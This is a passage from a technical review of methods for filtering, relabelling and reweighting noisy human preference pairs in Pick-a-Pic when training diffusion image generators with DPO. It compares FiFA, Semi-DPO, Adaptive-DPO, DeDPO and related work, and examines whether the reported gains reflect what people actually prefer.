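| Model | Training pairs | PickScore | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD1.5 | None | 20.82 | – |
| SD1.5 | 850,000 | 21.19 | 56 |
| SD1.5 | 5,000 | 21.64 | 14 |
| SDXL | None | 22.23 | – |
| SDXL | 850,000 | 22.73 | 1,760 |
| SDXL | 5,000 | 22.76 | 18 |

For SD1.5, filtering more than doubles the gain, from 0.37 to 0.82. For SDXL, the two gains are nearly equal, but filtering saves computing time. The 18 hours include scoring the images and prompts. The 1,760 hours are an estimate, because Yang and colleagues used a publicly released SDXL checkpoint for the full-data result. They timed 20 training steps and scaled up to the checkpoint's 1,000 steps.

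The two SDXL models differed more in human ratings than in PickScore. On 400 prompts from the HPSv2 benchmark, with three annotators per prompt, 54.8% of votes on overall quality went to the filtered model, 37.0% went to the full-data model, and the rest were ties. Excluding ties, the filtered model won about 60% of the votes, far more than chance would explain. It also led by 17 percentage points on visual appeal and by 15 on match to the prompt.

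### Did the choice of pairs cause the gain?

The filtered and full-data runs on SD1.5 also used different training settings, which could explain some of the gap between 21.19 and 21.64. The full run used a learning rate of 1e-8 and 2,048 pairs per update, while the filtered run used 1e-7 and 128 pairs. The filtered run used the Adam optimizer, under which the size of an update depends mainly on the learning rate. If the full run used Adam too, each of its updates moved the weights only about a tenth as far.

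Yang and colleagues found that SD1.5 did worse when trained on a random subset than on FiFA's subset, which helps separate the two explanations. They describe the higher learning rate and smaller batch as their settings for training on less data, so they presumably used them for the random subset too. If so, it matters which pairs go into a small subset.

No full-data run used the small-data settings, so the comparison with a random subset can't show that the 5,000 chosen pairs are better than the full set. Such a run would take little compute. In 1,000 updates of 128 pairs each, the model would see 128,000 different pairs once, whereas the filtered run goes through its 5,000 pairs about 26 times. The human vote doesn't resolve the question either, because it compared only the filtered and full-data versions of SDXL, which were trained with different settings.

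The other ablations, also mostly on SD1.5, point to the margin as the main ingredient:

- Pairs with low margins gave the worst PickScore of all the selections by component, below even random pairs.
- Prompt rating and diversity made little difference on their own, but adding them to the margin gave better results than the margin alone.
- Choosing pairs by the winner's score did worse than FiFA, as did choosing them by their DPO loss or by how well they represent the whole dataset.
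- PickScore rose as the subset grew to 5,000 pairs and fell beyond that. Yang and colleagues blame overfitting in the smaller subsets and uninformative pairs in the larger ones.

PickScore chose the pairs in these tests and also graded the results, so a second scoring model is a useful check. Yang and colleagues also ran FiFA on HPD v2, this time with HPSv2 choosing the pairs. The table shows how much higher or lower each model scored after filtered training than after full-data training, on Pick-a-Pic's test prompts:

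| Dataset and scorer that chose the pairs | Model | Change in PickScore | Change in HPSv2 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic v2, PickScore | SD1.5 | +0.45 | +0.58 |
| Pick-a-Pic v2, PickScore | SDXL | +0.03 | +0.10 |
| HPD v2, HPSv2 | SD1.5 | −0.01 | +0.57 |
| HPD v2, HPSv2 | SDXL | −0.08 | +0.28 |

The advantage also appears on the scorer that wasn't used to select pairs on Pick-a-Pic, but not on HPD v2, where SDXL's PickScore is slightly lower after filtered training (22.24) than before training (22.28). Filtering by margin can therefore raise the score from the network used for filtering without raising the score from another.

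### When the margin contradicts the label

FiFA takes the absolute value of the PickScore margin, so the margin doesn't depend on which image the user chose. If PickScore gives the chosen image 19 and the rejected one 23, the margin is 4, just as it would be if the scores were swapped. The pair then has a good chance of entering the subset with a label that PickScore contradicts.

Yang and colleagues don't report how many of the 5,000 pairs are like this. If a difference in PickScore works like a reward difference in the Bradley-Terry model, users would choose the lower-scoring image in about 5% of pairs with a margin of 3, or roughly 240 in 5,000. The real number may be lower, because PickScore was trained on these same choices.

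High-margin pairs in which the user's choice contradicts PickScore could harm training out of proportion to their number. The two images differ in obvious ways, so a wrong label may teach the model to leave out something the prompt asked for. Filtering on the signed margin instead of its absolute value would exclude every contradicted pair, including those where the user had a good reason to disagree with PickScore.

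Yang and colleagues also changed the DPO loss to follow PickScore's estimate of which image is better, which in effect reverses most contradicted labels. FiFA's subset still did better than the alternatives, including a subset chosen by margin alone, so its advantage doesn't seem to depend on how training handles the contradicted pairs.

### Are close calls useless?

Yang and colleagues support their preference for large margins with a theorem from experimental design. The theorem assumes that an image's reward is a weighted sum of its features, and that each observation is this reward plus random noise. Under these assumptions, pairs whose features differ a lot, and in many ways, give the most precise estimate of the weights, just as widely spaced points determine the slope of a line more precisely than points close together.

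Pick-a-Pic records choices rather than rewards, and this changes the answer for very large differences. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the information that a pair gives about how heavily people weigh the quality in which its images differ is proportional to

d² × σ(d) × (1 − σ(d))

where d is the true reward difference. The value is 0.06 at d = 0.5, peaks at 0.44 near d = 2.4, and falls to 0.17 at d = 5. A close call is mostly noise, but an overwhelming favourite is also uninformative, because everyone knew which image would win.

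Yang and colleagues removed the 10% of pairs with the largest margins before applying FiFA, and performance dropped clearly. But that 10% is 85,000 pairs, 17 times the size of the subset, so the test removed most of the pairs that FiFA would normally choose from. It shows that high margins matter, but not whether the pairs with the most extreme margins are too easy.

The LPO paper gives some evidence that moderate filtering works best. Its method creates new pairs during training and keeps a pair only if the reward model's probabilities for the two images differ by more than a threshold. A higher threshold makes the preferences clearer but leaves fewer pairs. SD1.5's PickScore was 21.22 at a threshold of 0.3, 21.57 at 0.5 and 21.35 at 0.6.

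*Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* (2025) tested margins without human labels. A model generated four images for each prompt, and a reward model scored them. DPO on the pair with the largest margin learned fastest and ended highest, DPO on the pair with the smallest margin learned slowest, and DPO on all six possible pairs came in between. Human mistakes can't explain this ranking, so close pairs seem to be weak training data even when their labels match the reward model's scores exactly.

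Work on language models is less unanimous. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) does the opposite of FiFA and keeps the pairs with the smallest reward gaps. It computes these gaps by comparing a model that has already had preference training with that model's reference. A small gap means the trained model hasn't learned to separate the pair, so DPO has the most room to improve the model on it. A small PickScore margin comes from a separate scoring model and doesn't depend on what the generator has learned. The two rules therefore select pairs by different properties and conflict less directly than they seem to.

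Close calls may also be useful later in training. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues for training language models on them in a suitable way instead of dropping them. For image generators, *Curriculum-DPO++* (2026) starts with the pairs that have the widest score gaps and adds narrower ones in stages, leaving out only pairs below a minimum gap. In the slides for their paper, Yang and colleagues also suggest ordering pairs by margin. FiFA trains on one fixed subset, so its results don't show what close calls would add once a model has learned the easy pairs.

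### Winners that win on several counts

A margin from one scoring model combines everything that the model responds to. The LPO paper instead checks each pair on three separate scores, a method it calls multi-preference consistent filtering. The winner must match the prompt at least as well as the loser, by both CLIP score and VQAScore. Three versions of the rule differ in how they treat the aesthetic score:

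- the strict rule requires the winner's aesthetic score to be at least as high as the loser's;
- the middle rule lets it be up to 0.5 lower;
- the loose rule lets it be up to 1 lower.

Unlike FiFA, these rules depend on which image won, so they remove pairs whose labels contradict the scores. They are meant to find winners that would still be better after training adds noise to both images.

The filtered pairs from v1 don't train the generator directly. They train a latent reward model, a scoring model made from parts of the diffusion network itself, which can judge images that are still full of noise. While the generator is producing an image, the method samples four versions of the next step, and the reward model picks the best and the worst. The generator then learns from those new pairs. The LPO paper gives these results for SD1.5:

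| Filter | Pairs with a winner | Aesthetic score | GenEval | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 5.47 | 42.6 | 20.56 |
| None | 511,840 | 5.77 | 45.7 | 21.49 |
| Strict | 101,573 | 6.39 | 45.8 | 21.61 |
| Middle | 168,539 | 5.95 | 48.4 | 21.69 |
| Loose | 201,885 | 5.75 | 48.6 | 21.47 |

Training without any filter raises PickScore by 0.93. The middle rule, which the LPO paper adopts, adds another 0.20, and the loose rule adds nothing. The filters have a much larger effect on what kind of images the generator makes. The strict rule produces the most attractive images but barely improves prompt-following, while the middle and loose rules nearly double the gain on GenEval.

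The reward models show the same split. With the strict rule, the reward model's preferences correlated at 0.49 with differences in aesthetic score and at 0.10 with differences in CLIP score. With the loose rule, the correlations were −0.12 and 0.45.

The strict rule weakens prompt-following even though all three rules require the winner to match the prompt at least as well as the loser. The LPO paper's explanation is that a diffusion network, unlike CLIP, has not been explicitly trained to compare images with text, so it overfits to how the images look. The strict rule makes this easy because every winner it keeps is at least as attractive as the loser. A reward model can therefore get the labels right from appearance alone, which it can't do under the loose rule.

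Judging by the pair counts, the strict rule also seems to remove few mistakes. It keeps almost exactly half of the pairs that pass the loose rule, as we would expect if its score predicted users' choices no better than chance. It mostly adds a preference for attractive images that is absent from the labels.

It is unknown whether these rules would help ordinary Diffusion-DPO. A reward model uses the pairs only to learn which images are better, and the generator then trains on its own images. Diffusion-DPO trains the generator directly on the stored images, so discarding 67% of the pairs also shrinks the generator's training set.

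### Keeping 500 images instead of pairs

Wu, Ruan and colleagues select far more aggressively. They score every prompt-image combination in Pick-a-Pic v2 with HPSv2 and keep the top 500 out of 1,029,802, about one in 2,060. They ignore the users' choices, so an image can qualify even if it lost its comparison, and human preference affects the selection only through the scoring model.

They use the 500 images as demonstrations of what the generator should produce. Their method, Diffusion-DRO, lowers the model's denoising error on the demonstrations and pushes the model away from images it has just generated itself. Those fresh images take the place of the losers. The table gives results for SD1.5 on Pick-a-Pic's test prompts:

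| Training | PickScore | Aesthetic score | CLIP score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.68 | 5.93 | 0.337 | 0.18 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 21.00 | 5.96 | 0.343 | 0.34 |
| Fine-tuning on the 500 images | 21.24 | 6.34 | 0.329 | 0.76 |
| The same, then Diffusion-DPO | 21.31 | 6.35 | 0.333 | 0.79 |
| Diffusion-DRO | 21.52 | 6.40 | 0.339 | 0.85 |

Plain fine-tuning on 500 images beats Diffusion-DPO on every measure except the CLIP score, and adding Diffusion-DPO afterwards changes little. Wu, Ruan and colleagues chose the best fine-tuned checkpoint by PickScore on the same test prompts, which slightly favours fine-tuning, but this advantage can't explain the large difference in ImageReward.

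This seems to conflict with Yang and colleagues' finding that choosing pairs by the winner's score works poorly, but the training methods differ. Diffusion-DPO learns from the contrast within a pair, and a pair with an excellent winner may have an excellent loser too, whereas fine-tuning needs only the good image. SD1.5 is also a weak model, so the best images in the dataset are much better than its own. Nobody has shown that the same 500 would help SDXL.

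People preferred Diffusion-DRO to the original SD1.5 on 75% of prompts, and to SD1.5 fine-tuned and then trained with Diffusion-DPO on 57%. Each comparison used 60 prompts, and 35 votes decided the winner on each prompt. The second result is a split of 34 prompts to 26, which could easily be chance, so it doesn't establish that Diffusion-DRO improves on fine-tuning followed by Diffusion-DPO.

Chen and colleagues combine a minimum margin with a top-score rule to build pairs from real photographs. They start with 25,096 photographs from HPDv3 and keep the 10,475 most colourful. They then use SD1.5 to repaint part of each photograph, and the worse copy becomes the loser. They drop pairs with a PickScore margin below 2 points (0.02 on the smaller scale), which leaves 4,041, and keep the 512 whose photographs have the highest PickScore. The process takes about 52 GPU hours and no human labels.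 Because the loser is a damaged copy, there is little doubt about which image should win, so PickScore serves mainly to select for quality.

### What else a filter changes

FiFA removes most of the dataset's prompts along with its noisy labels. It keeps about 2,000 of the 58,960 prompts that Lee and colleagues count in v2, or 3.4%. Selecting by margin alone would have lowered the average prompt rating from 6.81 in the full dataset to 5.71. This may be because a vague or badly written prompt is more likely to produce one usable image and one failure, which gives the pair a large margin. FiFA's rating term corrects for this.

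Selecting pairs by margin also narrows the range of subjects. In a test on prompts that were heavily repeated or shared keywords, Yang and colleagues found that FiFA roughly matched the full data with its distance term but did worse without it. Top-500 selection has no such safeguard, and it ranks all images together even though scoring models learn only from comparisons between images for the same prompt. Nothing in that training makes scores comparable across prompts. Some subjects may score highly whatever the image looks like, and a single ranking would then favour them.

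Filtering may also change what the model learns. If close calls are mostly about style, a subset of clear wins teaches the model to avoid visible failures, such as leaving out a cat the prompt asked for, but teaches it little about which of two competent styles people like. Large margins could also be more common when the two images come from different generators or guidance scales, and filtering would then push the model further towards one generator's look. Researchers could check this by comparing the generator names in the selected pairs with those in the full dataset, but none of these papers reports such a count.

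Filtering cannot add better images to the dataset. In their slides, Yang and colleagues call current offline datasets too outdated and ask for more high-quality winning images from newer models.

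## Is it better to relabel or reweight doubtful pairs than to discard them?

FiFA discards more than 99% of Pick-a-Pic v2. *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (2025) argues that training only on pairs without conflicts uses the data inefficiently and doesn't fix the DPO loss's inability to handle conflicts. Researchers can instead keep the doubtful pairs and either relabel or reweight them.

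### Outvoting the user

The simplest way to relabel pairs is by majority vote. Zhang and colleagues relabeled every pair in v2 this way, with one vote each from PickScore, ImageReward, HPS, the aesthetic score and the original human label. After ordinary Diffusion-DPO, SD1.5 had an ImageReward of 0.32 on Pick-a-Pic's validation prompts with the new labels, compared with 0.16 with the original ones. Its PickScore was 21.28, compared with 21.05. Because ImageReward helped determine the new labels, its increase is weaker evidence of improvement than an increase in an independent metric would be.

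The user's choice decides this vote only when the four scoring models split two against two. If at least three of them agree, their choice becomes the label regardless of what the user picked. The four votes also aren't independent, since PickScore, HPS and the aesthetic score are all built on CLIP. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many labels changed.

In *BalancedDPO*, Tamboli, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) label each pair by a vote among scoring models, without using the user's choice. They prefer votes to a sum of scores because the models use different scales, and the one with the widest range would dominate a sum. On Pick-a-Pic prompts, their model's win rate was 85.2% by HPS and 78.4% by CLIP score, 14.5 and 20.2 percentage points above Diffusion-DPO's. But BalancedDPO also replaces the reference model with the current model from time to time, so the new labels may not account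 for the whole gain.

### Semi-DPO: a separate label at each noise level

A vote still gives each pair one label, even if each image is better in some way. Liu and colleagues give the example of a prompt for a cow and her calf grazing. Image A follows the prompt and is well composed but looks flat, while image B has finer texture but matches the prompt less well. If the user picks A, the DPO update pushes the model towards everything that distinguishes A from B, including the flat look. Another pair may push the model towards finer texture. These conflicting gradients cause the extra variance that Liu and colleagues derive.

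Their solution, Semi-DPO, relies on the order in which a diffusion model builds an image. Composition takes shape at high noise levels and detail at low ones, so A can be the winner at high noise and B at low noise. The method has five steps:

1. PickScore, HPS v2, ImageReward, the CLIP score and the aesthetic score rate both images in every pair. A pair counts as clean if all five agree with the user. This leaves 176,999 of the 851,293 pairs in v2, or 21%.
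2. The generator trains on the clean pairs with the ordinary Diffusion-DPO loss.
3. The trained generator assigns pseudo-labels to the other pairs, one noise level at a time. If the number inside the DPO sigmoid is positive, the recorded winner stays the winner. If it is negative, the two images swap places.
4. A filter keeps only the confident pseudo-labels, those for which this number is far from zero. It divides the noise levels into ten intervals and initially keeps the top fifth in each.
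5. The generator trains on the clean pairs and the confident pseudo-labels together. Steps 3 to 5 then run once more.

To check the pseudo-labels, Liu and colleagues held back 3,992 clean pairs. The generator picked the right winner in 73% of them at low noise but only 59% at the highest noise. They therefore raised the confidence threshold wherever accuracy fell below 70%.

Accuracy could be lower on the doubtful pairs than on the held-back pairs, because the user and all five scoring models agree on the held-back pairs. It could also be higher, because the test included every prediction while training uses only the confident ones. Nobody has labelled the doubtful pairs separately for composition and detail, so accuracy on them can't be checked directly.

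The doubtful group also combines pairs that the scoring models rank differently from one another with pairs that all five rank opposite to the user. The second kind is more likely to contain slips, but the paper doesn't count it separately. *PLC-DPO* raises a related concern that many methods for noisy labels treat a label as either right or reversed, when some pairs contain no useful preference. Semi-DPO's confidence threshold should remove some of those pairs.

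Liu and colleagues report these results on Pick-a-Pic test prompts. MPS, the Multi-dimensional Preference Score, is a scoring model that was not used in the filtering.

| Model | Training | ImageReward | PickScore | MPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD1.5 | None | 0.09 | 20.57 | 9.64 |
| SD1.5 | Diffusion-DPO, all pairs | 0.30 | 20.95 | 10.14 |
| SD1.5 | Clean pairs only | 0.56 | 21.15 | 10.55 |
| SD1.5 | Semi-DPO, one round | 0.79 | 21.49 | 11.02 |
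| SD1.5 | Semi-DPO, two rounds | 0.80 | 21.52 | 11.03 |
| SDXL | None | 0.72 | 22.03 | 11.81 |
| SDXL | Diffusion-DPO, all pairs | 0.95 | 22.47 | 12.21 |
| SDXL | Semi-DPO, two rounds | 1.06 | 22.35 | 12.55 |

For SD1.5, discarding the doubtful pairs accounts for about half of Semi-DPO's lead over Diffusion-DPO in ImageReward. Relabelling some of them and adding them back accounts for the other half, nearly all of it in the first round. This is the most direct evidence that relabelling beats discarding, but the second half may come from the 4,000 extra training steps in each round, since no run spends those steps on the clean pairs alone. It may also come from having more pairs rather than better labels, since no run adds the same doubtful pairs with their original labels.

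The choice of scoring models also matters. Training on the clean pairs gave an ImageReward of 0.42 when only the CLIP and aesthetic scores had to agree with the user, and 0.56 when all five scores did. The stricter filter also raised MPS, a measure it didn't use, from 10.40 to 10.55.

The SDXL results are mixed. Semi-DPO has a lower PickScore than Diffusion-DPO, and its GenEval score is only slightly higher (58.4% against 58.0%). On T2I-CompBench++, Diffusion-DPO scores higher in five of the eight categories, including colour, shape and texture.

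Liu and colleagues report that Semi-DPO takes about 132 GPU hours to train SD1.5 on the clean pairs and then for one round, compared with 192 for Diffusion-DPO. A second round brings the total to 228 hours and adds little improvement.

### Losses that allow for wrong labels

Other methods keep every label and build the possibility of error into the loss. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *DeDPO*, describe two that come from work on language models. Conservative DPO, by Mitchell, mixes the loss with its label-swapped version. Robust DPO, by Chowdhury and colleagues, subtracts the swapped version and rescales the result. Both need an assumed flip rate e, the share of labels that are wrong:

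conservative loss = (1 − e) × loss + e × swapped loss

robust loss = [ (1 − e) × loss − e × swapped loss ] / (1 − 2e)

A pair that the model has already learned might have a loss of 0.049 under the recorded label and 3.049 under the swapped one. At a flip rate of 20%, the conservative loss is 0.8 × 0.049 + 0.2 × 3.049 = 0.65. The robust loss is (0.039 − 0.610) / 0.6 = −0.95.

The conservative loss is lowest when the model gives the recorded winner an 80% chance, so training lowers that probability if it reaches 95%. This limits the damage from a wrong label, but it also weakens what the model learns from a correct one.

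The robust loss is designed so that labelling errors cancel on average. A pair with a robust loss of −0.95 when labelled correctly would have a robust loss of 4.05 when labelled wrongly. With 80% right labels and 20% wrong ones, the average is 0.8 × (−0.95) + 0.2 × 4.05 = 0.05, the same as the ordinary loss with the right label. The errors cancel only if the assumed flip rate is correct and every pair is equally likely to be mislabelled. Pick-a-Pic's flip rate is unknown, and its errors are probably more common among close calls.

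### Using the model's own predictions as weights

Instead of assuming one error rate for all pairs, a loss can use what the model has learned about each one. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ViPO*, do this with a single extra term. If p is the probability that the model gives to the recorded winner, their Poly-DPO loss is

loss = −log p + α × (1 − p)

The extra term multiplies the usual gradient weight, 1 − p, by 1 + αp. On Pick-a-Pic v2, α = 8 worked best. The table compares the resulting weights with those of the other losses, assuming a 20% flip rate for the conservative and robust versions.

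| Loss | Model favours the winner (p = 0.95) | Undecided (p = 0.50) | Model favours the loser (p = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Conservative DPO | −0.15 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Robust DPO | 0.38 | 0.83 | 1.28 |
| Poly-DPO, α = 8 | 0.43 | 2.50 | 1.33 |

Comparisons within each row matter more than the absolute sizes, which a different learning rate can offset. The first three losses give a pair the most influence when the model's preference contradicts the label. *ROPO* (2024), a paper on language models, warns that this weighting may amplify noise. Poly-DPO instead gives the most influence to pairs where the model has no clear preference, and about half as much to pairs where its preference contradicts the label.

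Adaptive-DPO, from Zhang and colleagues, looks at how predictions change during training. It compares the current model with saved running averages of its earlier weights and computes two quantities for each pair:

- disagreement, which is one minus the average probability that the copies give to the recorded winner;
- instability, which is the variance of the copies' preference for that image.

The first is meant to catch obvious mistakes, and the second to catch pairs judged by unusual or complicated criteria. Adaptive-DPO multiplies the two to get u, and for SD1.5 the pair's weight is 1 / (1 + 10u). A second term trains the model toward a wider gap between winner and loser on pairs with a low u.

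Disagreement and instability are multiplied to give u, so a pair loses weight only if it has some of both. With a disagreement of 0.9 and an instability of 0.3, u is 0.27 and the weight is 0.27. If the instability is only 0.01, u is 0.009 and the weight is 0.92. A pair therefore keeps nearly its full weight when every copy contradicts its label to the same degree.

Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on v2 with its original labels. The table shows ImageReward on the validation prompts:

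| Training | SD1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.15 | 0.51 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.16 | 0.87 |
| Robust DPO | 0.20 | 0.93 |
| Relabelling by vote, then Diffusion-DPO | 0.32 | – |
| Adaptive-DPO | 0.43 | 0.95 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that standard methods for noisy labels can't solve the problem in real preference data. The SD1.5 results fit that conclusion, but on SDXL, Robust DPO comes within 0.02 of Adaptive-DPO and matches it on HPS.

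Adaptive-DPO did much better than Diffusion-DPO when Zhang and colleagues deliberately flipped labels. With 30% of labels flipped, SD1.5 trained with Adaptive-DPO still reached 0.31, losing about a fifth of its gain, while Diffusion-DPO lost 68%. The weighting clearly reduces the influence of random errors, but its success depends on the formula that turns u into a weight. Two other formulas gave 0.21 and 0.07, and the latter is worse than using no weights. Removing the second term only lowered the score from 0.43 to 0.41.

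Poly-DPO can be compared with Semi-DPO because the two papers share authors and report matching scores for their SD1.5 baselines. On Pick-a-Pic test prompts, Poly-DPO's ImageReward is 0.68, above the 0.56 from training only on clean pairs and below Semi-DPO's 0.80. On GenEval the order reverses:

| Training | SD1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO | 43.0 | 58.0 |
| Semi-DPO | 47.3 | 58.4 |
| Poly-DPO | 49.9 | 60.3 |

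Keeping every pair and changing its weight can work about as well as relabelling, and it needs no scoring models. Semi-DPO's lead on preference scores may be partly due to picking its clean pairs with the same models that produce those scores. Poly-DPO's results also benefited, though less, because α was chosen using prompts from the sets on which those results are reported.

Reweighting may be unnecessary when labels are more consistent. *ViPO* also introduces a dataset of one million pairs from newer generators, on which the best α was about zero, making the method equivalent to ordinary DPO. Vision-language models labelled those pairs, so the labels lack the differences between users found in Pick-a-Pic.

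### A few human labels and many from a model

Pham and colleagues ask how to train when only some of the labels come from people. They started with the 5,000 pairs in FiFA's subset, kept the human labels on 1,250 of them, and had the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL label the other 3,750. Their method, DeDPO, uses the human labels to correct for Qwen's mistakes:

loss = average loss on all pairs with Qwen's labels + average over the human-labelled pairs of (loss with the human label − loss with Qwen's label)

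The correction is zero when Qwen and the person agree, and it is multiplied by four when they disagree, because only one in four pairs has a human label. If Qwen is wrong on 20% of pairs, it makes 1,000 mistakes in the full set, 250 of them on human-labelled pairs. Multiplying those 250 corrections by four offsets all 1,000 mistakes, as long as the human-labelled pairs are a random sample.

The table shows PickScores on PartiPrompts:

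| Training | SD1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, 1,250 human labels | 21.76 | 22.57 |
| DPO, 5,000 human labels | 21.88 | 22.84 |
| DPO, 1,250 human and 3,750 Qwen labels | 21.71 | 22.61 |
| DeDPO, the same labels | 21.91 | 22.83 |

Adding Qwen's labels without the correction made SD1.5 slightly worse than leaving those pairs out, and barely helped SDXL. With the correction, both models did as well as when they were trained on all 5,000 human labels.

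The correction may not fully explain the SD1.5 results. In a separate check, Qwen's labels matched human labels on about 80% of pairs, while CLIP's matched on about 50%, no better than random guessing. Yet DeDPO with CLIP's labels raised SD1.5 to 21.90. Such uninformative labels can't teach the model much, so the improvement over 21.76 may come from the extra weight on some human labels, or from chance. The SDXL results fit the theory. CLIP's labels gave 22.57, the same as leaving those pairs out, and Qwen's gave 22.83.

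More machine-labelled pairs didn't help much either. With about 1,200 human labels, SD1.5's score under DeDPO was 21.91 with 3,000 extra pairs, 21.96 with 38,000 and 21.89 with 98,000. Ordinary DPO peaked at 21.82 with 8,000 extra pairs and then fell to 21.69. DeDPO protects the model from bad labels, but most of the extra pairs don't improve its score.

Pham and colleagues also tried having the generator label pairs, as Semi-DPO does. This breaks one of their assumptions, because the generator has already trained on the human labels. It learns to reproduce them, so DeDPO's corrections shrink towards zero even if the generator's other labels are wrong. With these labels, DeDPO beat ordinary DPO by only 0.05 on SD1.5 and 0.02 on SDXL. Semi-DPO has no correction of this kind and relies on its clean pairs and confidence threshold to keep errors from building up.

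DeDPO's formula could also help with Pick-a-Pic's own labels, though none of these papers tries this. Researchers could have several people carefully relabel a random sample of pairs, then use the new labels where the formula calls for human labels and the original labels where it calls for cheap ones.

### A separate caption for each image

In *Dual Caption Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models*, Saeidi, Luo and colleagues (2025) keep the labels and change the prompts. They argue that the original prompt usually describes the winner better than the loser, which makes it harder for the model to predict the noise in the loser. They also found that the CLIP scores of winners and losers in Pick-a-Pic v2 overlap heavily, so the prompt is little help in distinguishing them.

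Their method, DCPO, gives each image its own text. They took 20,000 pairs from v2, cleaned them, and had the vision-language models LLaVA and Emu2 write captions for both images. The loss is the same as in Diffusion-DPO, except that each noise prediction uses the image's own caption. In a hybrid version, another language model then rewrites the loser's caption so that it fits the image less well. The results are for Stable Diffusion 2.1:

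| Training | PickScore | HPS v2.1 | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.30 | 25.17 | 47.8 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 20.36 | 25.10 | 48.6 |
| DCPO, LLaVA captions | 20.46 | 25.10 | 49.7 |
| DCPO, hybrid | 20.57 | 25.62 | 51.0 |

Giving the loser an accurate caption could teach the model to avoid correct images. Suppose the prompt asks for a red cube on a blue sphere, and the loser shows a blue cube on a red sphere. DPO with the original prompt teaches the model not to swap the colors, but with an accurate caption for the loser, it teaches the model not to draw a blue cube on a red sphere even when the prompt asks for one. The hybrid version makes the loser a poor match for its text again, which may be why it does best.

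The gains are small, and the captions may not explain all of them. DCPO was trained on the cleaned pairs, while Saeidi and colleagues describe the comparison models as trained on Pick-a-Pic v2. Diffusion-DPO also improved PickScore by only 0.06 here, much less than in most other experiments, so it was a weak baseline.

### What if the minority isn't wrong?

All the methods that relabel or reweight pairs look for labels that don't fit a general pattern, but a user with unusual taste produces such labels without making mistakes. Zhang and colleagues class both errors and "valid but niche preferences" as minority samples, and Adaptive-DPO reduces the influence of both.

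Ordinary DPO already favours the majority. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) found that, in language models, it learns the minority's preferences poorly. Methods for noisy labels can weaken or strengthen this effect. Suppose 70% of users prefer image A, 30% prefer image B, and everyone chose carefully. Ordinary DPO learns a 70% chance that A wins. With an assumed flip rate of 20%, conservative DPO learns 62%, while robust DPO learns 83% because it treats some of the 30% as errors. Relabelling every pair by majority vote removes the minority's preferences from the data and pushes the model towards certainty that A wins.

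The practical argument for following the majority is that a generator that knows nothing about its user has to serve everyone the same way, and images that suit 70% of people will satisfy more users than images that suit 30%. Some of the unusual labels are also mistakes, and Adaptive-DPO's results with flipped labels show how much a model can gain when training gives mistaken labels less weight. But these results can't show what happens to minority tastes, because random flips don't reflect anyone's taste. The scores can't show it either, because the scoring models learned a single reward from pooled choices.

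The alternative is to model the differences between users, as *PAL* does by giving each person an ideal point. Suppose the only feature is colourfulness, on a scale from 0 to 10, and one image is at 8 and the other at 3. A user with an ideal of 9 picks the first, and a user with an ideal of 2 picks the second. A model with one reward for everyone has to treat these labels as contradictory, but PAL can fit both. PAL builds each user's ideal point from a small number of shared points, so it can estimate a new user's ideal from a few choices.

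Pick-a-Pic includes the anonymous user IDs that this requires, and they could also help separate taste from error. If one user's unusual labels all favour muted colours, they probably reflect that person's taste, while mistakes should show no such pattern. Researchers could run this check on the labels that Semi-DPO swaps or Adaptive-DPO discounts, but neither paper reports doing so.

A user model such as PAL predicts which image a person will prefer, but a generator would still need information about the user as an extra input to use that prediction. A user who made only one or two choices also provides little data to learn from. A wish the user never typed, such as rain in the alleyway, can change with every prompt, so it would still look like noise.

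## Do the reported gains reflect what people prefer?

PickScore was trained on the choices in Pick-a-Pic v1. Researchers use it to select or relabel Pick-a-Pic pairs, train a generator on the result, and then use PickScore again to score the generator's images for Pick-a-Pic prompts. If the final score rises, the generator is making images that PickScore scores higher, but people may not find them any better.

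Filtering pairs by PickScore margin can raise a model's PickScore without an equal gain in what users prefer, even when every label is right. Suppose users always choose the sharper image, while PickScore gives one point for sharpness and one for soft lighting. If lighting is unrelated to users' choices, the winner has the softer light in half of the pairs. The margin is 2 in those pairs and 0 in the rest. A filter that keeps only wide margins leaves winners that are both sharper and more softly lit, and Diffusion-DPO then teaches the model both. PickScore rises by two points, but only the point for sharpness reflects what users wanted.

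Ordinary Diffusion-DPO avoids this problem because no scorer selects its pairs, although PickScore and the generator still learn from the same users.

The main studies differ in how far the scorers that cleaned the data overlap with those that graded the result:

| Study | What cleaned the data | What graded the result | Did people judge it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, FiFA | PickScore, with GPT-3.5 for prompts | PickScore, HPSv2, aesthetic score | Yes, 400 prompts |
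| Zhang and colleagues, relabelling by vote | PickScore, ImageReward, HPS, aesthetic score, user's label | PickScore, ImageReward, HPS, aesthetic score | No vote reported |
| Zhang and colleagues, Adaptive-DPO | No scorer | The same four scorers | No vote reported |
| LPO paper, consistent filtering | Aesthetic score, CLIP score, VQAScore | PickScore, HPSv2, ImageReward, aesthetic score, GenEval, T2I-CompBench++ | Yes, 200 prompts |
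| Wu, Ruan and colleagues, top 500 images | HPSv2 | PickScore, ImageReward, aesthetic score, CLIP score | Yes, 60 prompts |

Semi-DPO also uses PickScore and ImageReward for both jobs, although MPS and GenEval play no part in its filter.

Relabelling by vote is the most circular method in the table, because the four scorers whose votes can override the user's label are also used to evaluate the model. Adaptive-DPO still scored higher than relabelling on all four in Zhang and colleagues' validation test, so reusing the scorers may inflate a result but doesn't guarantee the highest score.

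Many researchers now report results from several scorers. *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (2025) uses five and *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) uses six, and both use test prompts from Pick-a-Pic v2. Whether a gain appears can depend on the scorer. When Yang and colleagues tested SDXL trained with Diffusion-DPO on the full data, PickScore had risen by 0.50 but the aesthetic score had fallen from 5.83 to 5.82.

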